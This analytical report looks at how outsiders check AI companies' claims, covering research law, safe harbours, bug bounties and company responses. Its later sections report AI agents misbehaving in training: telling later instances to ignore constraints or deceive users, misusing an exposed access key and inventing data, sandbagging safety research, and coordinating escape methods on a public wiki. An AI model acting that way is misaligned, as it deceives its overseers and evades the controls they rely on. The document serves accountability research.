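The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of the two US laws that matter most, lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. Longpre and colleagues thought a developer could use it against people who make a model behave in unintended ways, though they called the legal analysis complex. OpenAI made a similar argument when the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

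Since 2022, the Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and its wording is about security flaws. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

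The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Unscrambling a client program is probably closer to circumvention than asking a chatbot questions is. In October 2024, the government refused researchers' request for an exemption for studies of AI "trustworthiness", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

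Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against an exemption. She said the problems that researchers described came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, and might be a matter for legislators or another agency (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). An exemption would not have restored a suspended account. The NTIA, which the Office must consult, had supported the research, but the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024)).

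The refusal left researchers without explicit permission, though it didn't make the research illegal. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

Investigators who compare public documents or count public posts face little risk under either law. Those who test for illegal content should be much more careful. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain images can be a crime whatever the purpose, and a company's promise not to sue does not protect against prosecution.

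### Which companies protect outside research

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily offer two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would promise to try not to suspend their accounts and to reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the only judge of good faith.

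One objection to legal protection for researchers is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could judge afterwards. That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide what to do about a suspicious account much sooner. They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeal. Hobbyists without an institution behind them would depend mostly on the appeal.

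OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though it is unclear whether an unpaid hobbyist counts as academic. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protections. Longpre and others returned to the subject that year in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for a more robust way for outsiders to disclose flaws in AI systems.

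*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on seven questions about monitoring after release, including whether the company disclosed its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven, so none had disclosed such a policy. IBM scored 100%. OpenAI got 71%, Anthropic 57%, Google 43% and Meta 29%, but these totals don't show which questions each company passed. A company could also earn the point on the legal action question by disclosing a policy that gave researchers little protection.

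In January 2026 HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that its clients can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and agree not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. Companies have to opt in to the statement, whereas new programmes include HackerOne's older promise for security research by default.

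It is unclear whether any leading developer has adopted the AI version. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's questions. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but its policy of 7 May 2026 has its own safe harbour. This covers only vulnerabilities and leaves the judgement of good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination". HackerOne advises companies against judging good faith alone. On the public evidence, leading US developers offered some protection for security research by late 2026, and much less for other kinds of outside checking.

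### Whether bug bounties cover misleading claims

None of the major programmes appears to have a category for false or misleading statements by the company. Anthropic's bounty covers infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, which people can report by email. OpenAI also excludes model behaviour from its policy on assigning public identifiers to security flaws.

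OpenAI started a separate safety bounty in March 2026. It covers flaws such as one that lets an attacker hijack a customer's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI (2026) will consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to harm and have a definite fix. A substituted model or a missing safety report would rarely meet that standard.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour has a similar gap. It protects the study of a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and a company's failure to mention the base model in a launch announcement may not count as any of these. The safe harbour also requires the investigator to report the research to the company.

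Using a bounty programme can delay publication. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to disclose anything about a vulnerability until it gives written confirmation, for which it sets no deadline. That is reasonable for a security flaw in a server, but someone with evidence of a misleading claim is better off sending it to the press office or publishing it than submitting it to the bounty programme.

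### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Critics can also be drawn into a company's lawsuits. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served Nathan Calvin with two subpoenas for documents, one for him and one for his employer, Encode, which had campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner.

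The subpoenas were part of the litigation between OpenAI and Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #15* that Calvin said no such documents existed. In October Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation.

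Particle News reported that at least seven nonprofits, including the Midas Project, received subpoenas, and that six of them had no part in the lawsuit. The demands included donor information. Some of the groups said insurers had refused to cover them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied trying to intimidate anyone. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors, and that delivery by a sheriff was standard. The Decoder reported that he also denied OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. Fortune later wrote that the company had lobbied against the bill.

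OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief in the case. It had a weaker reason to ask the six groups outside the case. A party to a lawsuit may still legitimately look for hidden funding, and the demands alone don't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. But answering a subpoena takes time and money. The Midas Project kept going and made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex the following February, but an unpaid investigator with no lawyer might well have stopped.

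### Anthropic's takedown of copied source code

*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic then used copyright law to have copies removed. It sent GitHub a notice naming one repository (a project's online folder) and nearly 100 copies of it, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

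Anthropic and GitHub both contributed to the takedown's breadth. GitHub said Anthropic had alleged in its notice that all or most of the connected copies were infringing (Ars Technica). Many were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic publishes deliberately. One belonged to the developer Theo, who had only edited a small file and had none of the leaked source, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the law. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the breadth was accidental, and the company limited its request to the original repository and 96 copies (TechDefused).

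Removing full copies of leaked code is ordinary copyright enforcement, and there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to suppress criticism. The takedown didn't stop people discussing undercover mode, because they had quoted the relevant lines. This is a good model for reporting on client code. If a report quotes a few lines, gives the version number and explains how to find the lines in the official release, readers can check the claim without a full copy of the program, which a company could easily get taken down.

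### How companies answered the findings

The companies in the cases above reacted differently, and often in more than one way. Cursor promptly admitted which model it had used and blocked the method that had revealed it. A company loses relatively little by making such an admission when anyone can see the evidence.

Companies' most informative responses were postmortems. Anthropic's account of Claude Code's decline gave the date and cause of each fault, so outsiders could see which of their explanations were wrong. OpenAI, in its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, disclosed that it had overruled warnings from its testers.

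xAI twice blamed a person inside the company for changes to Grok's instructions. Outsiders could not check either story. In May 2025, though, xAI also began publishing its prompts, which people could at least compare with Grok's behaviour.

Partial answers, like Google's reply to the lawmakers about Gemini 2.5 or OpenAI's statement to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, are easy to mistake for full ones. Investigators can avoid this by listing their original questions and marking which ones the company answered.

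A company's silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI didn't explain the GPT-5.4 labels on GPT-5.5 conversations. It may have been hiding a substitution, or its staff may have thought a display fault didn't need a reply.

The table gives the intervals for eight cases with usable dates.

| Case | Began | Public report | Response | Report to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2's base model | 19 March 2026 | By 20 March | Cursor confirmed it | Within a day |
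| ChatGPT's safety router | Unknown | 27 September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September | 1 day |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | xAI explained on 16 May | 2 days |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions | 9 June 2026 | 9 June | Anthropic apologised by 11 June | Up to 2 days |
| Bing's secret instructions | 7 February 2023 | 8 February | Microsoft confirmed them on 14 February | 6 days |
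| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing card | 25 March 2025 | About 2 April | Google published it on 16 April | About 14 days |
| Claude Code's decline | 4 March 2026 | 2 April | Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April | 21 days |
| Claude Code's hidden marker | 2 April 2026 | 30 June | Anthropic removed it at the start of July | Days |

Finding the problem sometimes took much longer than getting a response. Public versions of Claude Code contained the marker for 89 days before Thereallo's analysis appeared, and Anthropic removed the marker in the next release. The postmortem came 50 days after the first of the three changes it described.

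Anthropic had already fixed two of the three Claude Code faults by 10 April, before the 21 days were over.

Fast responses aren't necessarily more honest than slow ones. Cursor could confirm its base model without investigating, whereas Anthropic first had to find its bugs. The table also leaves out complaints that never got an answer, so it probably makes companies look more responsive than they are.

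### Which changes lasted

Most companies' responses fixed a single fault. xAI deleted Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump in February 2025, but that didn't prevent another unauthorised change in May. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts, which was a lasting but incomplete change.

Anthropic fixed the three bugs described in its September 2025 postmortem, but different faults got past its tests the next spring. It made one lasting change after the hobbyist Weiss extracted a document on Claude's character. The company published the document, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

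A company's next release is usually the best test of whether it will keep a promise. Cursor said it would name the base model next time, and it did so for Composer 2.5. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It added a visible notice for model switches in Codex, but months later, ChatGPT Pro subscribers whose model had been downgraded still saw the name of the one they had selected.

There is little sign that such episodes have made companies more open in general. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter. But only seven companies agreed to submit reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the changes to the questions are less likely to explain that drop.

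### Changes that make the next check harder

Cursor blocked traffic interception right after Fynn had used it, which makes the block the clearest countermeasure in these cases. Cursor may also have had ordinary security reasons, but either way, anyone who wants to check a later Composer model the same way has to get past the block first.

Hidden reasoning is a more important obstacle. In March 2026, Anthropic stopped saving the text of Claude's reasoning, so users could no longer read it to find out why the tool had made a mistake. The change came weeks before Laurenzo's complaint and wasn't a reaction to it. OpenAI has gone further. Its safety bounty now rewards outsiders for reporting outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, which helps OpenAI close a source of evidence that other outsiders might use.

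Companies have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, since competitors can train their own models on it. They could keep it hidden and still give outsiders something to check, for example by publishing the amount of reasoning behind each answer. That figure would have helped settle the dispute over Vanik's logs.

Controls against abuse can also hinder investigators. OpenAI's safety bounty also pays for reports of ways to evade account restrictions or defeat its defences against automation. Closing these loopholes helps stop spammers, but an investigator who compares several accounts or sends hundreds of prompts can look much like a spammer. As companies get better at detecting this pattern, good-faith testing will become riskier unless investigators have a workable way to appeal restrictions.

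No case here clearly shows a company deleting a label to stop outside checks. The "resolved" field in ChatGPT's data was still there during the summer downgrades, months after users had started to rely on such metadata. But OpenAI could remove it at any time and has made no public promise to keep it.

### Why some findings moved companies

Paying customers, press coverage and easily repeatable evidence often occurred together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Laurenzo's complaint involved paying customers and press coverage, but nobody else could rerun Vanik's months of work, and Anthropic initially disputed his main explanation.

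Two cases at OpenAI are easier to compare because in both, paying ChatGPT customers were switched to another model. In September 2025, many users could trigger the safety router with an emotional message and see the result in the metadata. The head of ChatGPT confirmed the router within a day. In July 2026, the downgrade affected only certain accounts, so most people who tried to reproduce it would have found nothing wrong. The affected subscribers complained for longer and got a statement without details. OpenAI also had a reason to be vague in the second case, since describing its checks for suspicious accounts could help people evade them. Still, the comparison suggests that a company's response depends at least as much on how easily others can reproduce a finding as on how angry its customers are.

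Press coverage seems to help more with getting a reply from a company than with getting a complete answer. Google replied to reporters about Gemini 2.5 Pro within days but took another two weeks to publish the model card.

How much a company must give up to fix a problem probably also affects its response. Anthropic could delete the marker from Claude Code in one release and lose little, because it already had stronger protections. Cursor only had to add a name to its next announcement. Giving every downgraded subscriber the full model would use more of OpenAI's computing power each day, and keeping a promise to pause development could require a company to give up far more. An investigator can't change what those fixes require, but can ask for something easy to provide that still settles the question, such as a dated log of model changes or a visible notice when a different model answers.

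## Whether outside checking can keep up with the companies

Most of these findings came from one person or a small team looking into one product at one time. AI companies keep changing their products, so someone would have to repeat each check after every update to know whether the result still holds. Four things limit how much outsiders can check: the cost of running tests, the labour of checking the results, the attention a product attracts, and access to what happens inside the company. Progress on one doesn't necessarily help with the others, so cheaper tests may still leave an investigator without access to the evidence.

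### What has become cheap

Statistical tests of a provider are now cheap. An API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* covered 189 endpoints, and checking that many for changes every hour would cost about $100 a year at the price Chauvin and colleagues calculated.

AI models also now do much of the routine work. In the McGill audit, they played the user and scored the replies, and for Vanik they read thousands of session files. Few unpaid investigators could do that by hand.

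AI models have made possible findings much easier to produce, but only somewhat easier to confirm. People still had to confirm what the models found. Jain reran the benchmark with access to the answers blocked, and human experts made the final decisions on AISPA's labels.

### Labour: finding and fixing software flaws

Software security shows what can happen when finding problems gets cheap, because people there count both the reports and the repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos model to search for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

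| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Those that maintainers had received, reviewed or not | 5,087 |
| Those that maintainers had responded to | 3,635 |
| Those that maintainers had patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one in six possible flaws, and at the same pace the rest would take them about five times as long. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

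The security company VulnCheck criticized Glasswing's results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixed flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had reached maintainers but had no recorded fix.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained why VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws and Anthropic counted 629. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

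The trend in fixes depends heavily on whose count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own total was 421 in September, so that total rose by 208 in about the same period. On either count, fixes lagged behind discoveries, since Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws in those weeks.

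The backlog of unpatched flaws has grown even though maintainers are fixing a larger share. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of the reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 that curl had published, the project had rejected 19, rated six low-severity and not yet judged nine. Anthropic's 94.2% figure for real flaws covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl may also be an unusually hard target because many people had already searched its code.

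Claude also exaggerated severity. Among the flaws that had ratings from both Claude and maintainers in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. An investigator who asks a model to look for broken safety promises should expect some of the same exaggeration.

### Whether the comparison holds for safety claims

An AI agent could read every system card and policy page a company publishes and list hundreds of apparent contradictions. Many would have innocent explanations, such as an exception in another document, and someone would have to check each one. The software project curl now accepts low- and medium-severity security reports only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. A company's press office that received too many questions could just stop answering them.

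There are far fewer safety claims than software flaws, though, and correcting a claim is often easy. Cursor, for example, only had to name its base model. AI companies can also pay people to deal with reports, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are Anthropic's examples of its own programme's success, but they suggest that fixing flaws is less of a bottleneck when a company has staff to do it.

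Outsiders can confirm a repair to open-source software more easily than one involving an AI company's safety claims. Anyone can read an open-source patch and rerun the test that exposed the flaw. But when OpenAI said it had improved the checks that downgraded ChatGPT Pro subscribers, nobody outside the company could measure the improvement.

The security figures also suggest that sending fewer, better-checked reports works better. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that confirms each flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports to 15 projects. Cornelißen has an interest in presenting that work favourably, and the projects may have been easier to deal with, but Anthropic's rate is far lower, at 12%.

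### Which products get attention

Of the 26 accusations in the earlier table of outcomes, 18 concern OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and none concerns a chatbot sold by a Chinese company. The table exaggerates this imbalance because it lists well-known cases from English-language coverage. Still, outsiders mostly find faults in products they already use, so a fault in a little-used product can go unnoticed for a long time.

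Testing in only one language leaves a similar gap. In the McGill audit, Claude Haiku complied fully with harmful requests only in French. The audit had too few runs to show a real difference between the languages, but an English-only test would have shown no failures.

Several sources of evidence depend on very few people. Many of AISPA's prompts had no match in a second collection, so if the maintainer of one collection loses interest, some products may have no public record of their prompts. VulnCheck's count of flaws credited to Anthropic depends partly on Garrity's manual reading of security advisories, although he does have an employer.

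Ongoing projects help because they save records before anyone knows there will be a dispute. ConductAtlas does this for policy pages, and the prompt collections do it for hidden instructions. Automated trackers can also monitor an unpopular product as easily as a popular one, though somebody has to read the alerts.

Projects that rely on companies' answers have a different weakness, which is that they can't supply information a company withholds. In its transparency index, Stanford CRFM marked OpenAI's largest sources of licensed training data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI also scored zero on disclosure of what it paid those sources, although a company could earn that point just by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure.

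### What happens inside the companies

Customers never see some of the behaviour that matters most for safety. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from training or testing over the previous six months. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes each incident. The last column below is an inference about what someone outside the company might have been able to see.

| Incident | Model | Possible outside trace |
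|---|---|---|
| Wrote 27 summaries telling its later self to ignore constraints | Unreleased | None |
| Told its later self to deceive users | GPT-5.6 Sol, in training | None |
| Tried to get a county's data with an exposed access key, then made up numbers | Internal research model | Failed attempts to get in |
| Tried to upload its own file so it could cite it as a source | Unreleased | The file, if the upload worked |
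| Used a software repository as a message board | Several | None, as the repository was internal |
| Shared files through a public hosting service against instructions | Unreleased | The temporary files |

Models routinely summarize their work during long tasks so that a later instance can continue, and nobody outside the company sees these summaries. In one summary, a model recommended being "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*. OpenAI said it saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards, but outsiders can't check that either.

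Outsiders have detected AI companies' internal behaviour when it left traces on a public website. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers with about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used the wiki to exchange answers to timed search tasks and ways of escaping their restricted environment. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses, and some agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

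Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared in the records on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident on 5 September, a day after the researchers' report and 76 days after those visits. It said it had treated the behaviour as a research matter, not a security incident. The researchers' work was impressive, but it depended on the agents choosing a site with a public edit history. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. Many of them had presumably missed the activity or not known whose agents were responsible.

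In other cases, outsiders could repeat part of an internal study. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. In internal tests, the model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as improving capabilities. An outsider could try a similar comparison through the API, with roughly 500 independent items for each description. But only OpenAI could see that the gap had grown during training.

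### Evaluators whom companies let in

A few outside groups get much more access because a company invites them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. They described the scale of the attack and how the agents behaved, but called their investigation "brief". In October, METR reported that a longer review with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

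Evaluators with this access can answer questions that a hobbyist can't, but the company decides who gets access, for how long and what they may see. Evaluators also depend on employees to explain the records, which is one reason a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI drew so much attention.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI later said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond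 their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

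OpenAI told staff that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. It has not published specific evidence for the violations, so the public can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI is right about the violations, staff who don't know exactly what the rules allowed may tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators, without discussing the three people.

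### Proposed remedies

Hardware attestation, in which the processor certifies what it is running, would let a customer detect even a quantised version of the promised model. It wouldn't show that the model was safe, and for a closed model the customer would need the developer to publish a reference value. Cai and colleagues warn that attestation depends heavily on particular hardware. They also considered mathematical proofs that a provider ran the right model, but these are still very slow for large models. Dishonest resellers would have the most to lose from attestation, but other providers would probably resist it too, because they would have to buy suitable machines and could no longer quietly move customers to another model at busy times.

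Signed model names would be easier to introduce. The developer would attach a digital signature to each answer, covering the text and the name of the model that wrote it. A reseller couldn't forge the signature, so customers would know whether an answer came from, say, Claude Opus 5. A developer could still sign a false name, but the customer would then have lasting proof of what the developer had claimed. OpenAI has refused to explain the checks that limited some ChatGPT Pro accounts, so it might object to signed names, which would let a suspected abuser see immediately that the checks had worked.

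A public log of changes would let outsiders compare complaints with the dates of updates. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws shows how such a log could protect secrets. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that Anthropic was just saying "trust us" about its findings (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). In the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it tells the maintainer, then publishes the details once the disclosure period ends, so anyone can check that they match the hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), hashes are permanent and corrections stay visible. Anthropic also discloses there that three totals fell in November because many findings were duplicates.

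A company could do the same for system prompts and model versions, publishing a hash on the day of each change and the text later. It would need to add random text to a short entry, such as a model name, before hashing it, or outsiders could guess the entry by hashing every likely name. Outsiders could use the log to confirm that the company hadn't rewritten an entry, but not that it had entered every change. Companies have a reason not to announce some changes. Anthropic, for example, defended Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions by arguing that people can probe visible ones.

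Legal rights of access would help most with incidents inside companies, because approved researchers could see training logs and unreleased models without an invitation. At present, state investigators come closest to having such access, as with California's subpoena to OpenAI. Companies can object that the records contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. That objection has some basis, since some of the information in the dispute over the dismissals reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Another option is to protect employees who talk to outside groups. California law protects them when they report to the government or within the company. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

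Money would help with labour and attention. In August 2026 Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). Grants for outside checks of AI products could pay people to maintain prompt collections or test in neglected languages. Credits for using AI models would help less with human review, which is the main bottleneck. Funding from AI companies also creates doubts about independence, as OpenAI's payments for FrontierMath did. Funding from elsewhere can draw suspicion too, as when OpenAI demanded donor information from some of its critics.

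### Substitute for formal audits or addition to them

Informal checking has some advantages over formal audits. The Nightingale Collective didn't need an invitation, and OpenAI couldn't limit it to six days. Outsiders test the product that customers get, and they keep testing it after an auditor has left. They can often confirm or refute a claim about which model a product runs or what its prompt contains, and an audit of such a claim would add little.

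Outsiders don't have complete records of training, internal monitoring or unreleased models, so they can sometimes prove that an incident happened but can hardly ever show that none did. They also choose what to investigate, so a company that nobody has investigated can look as safe as one that has passed many checks. For claims about these areas, informal work can only complement an audit.

Hobbyist investigation can still affect what companies disclose and what auditors ask. The day after the wiki report, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour, and it published the six incidents eleven days later. The Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to be more open, so the report probably wasn't the only cause. Auditors could take up questions that hobbyists have raised but can't answer, such as how many ChatGPT Pro accounts got a smaller model and how many of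 those had done anything wrong.
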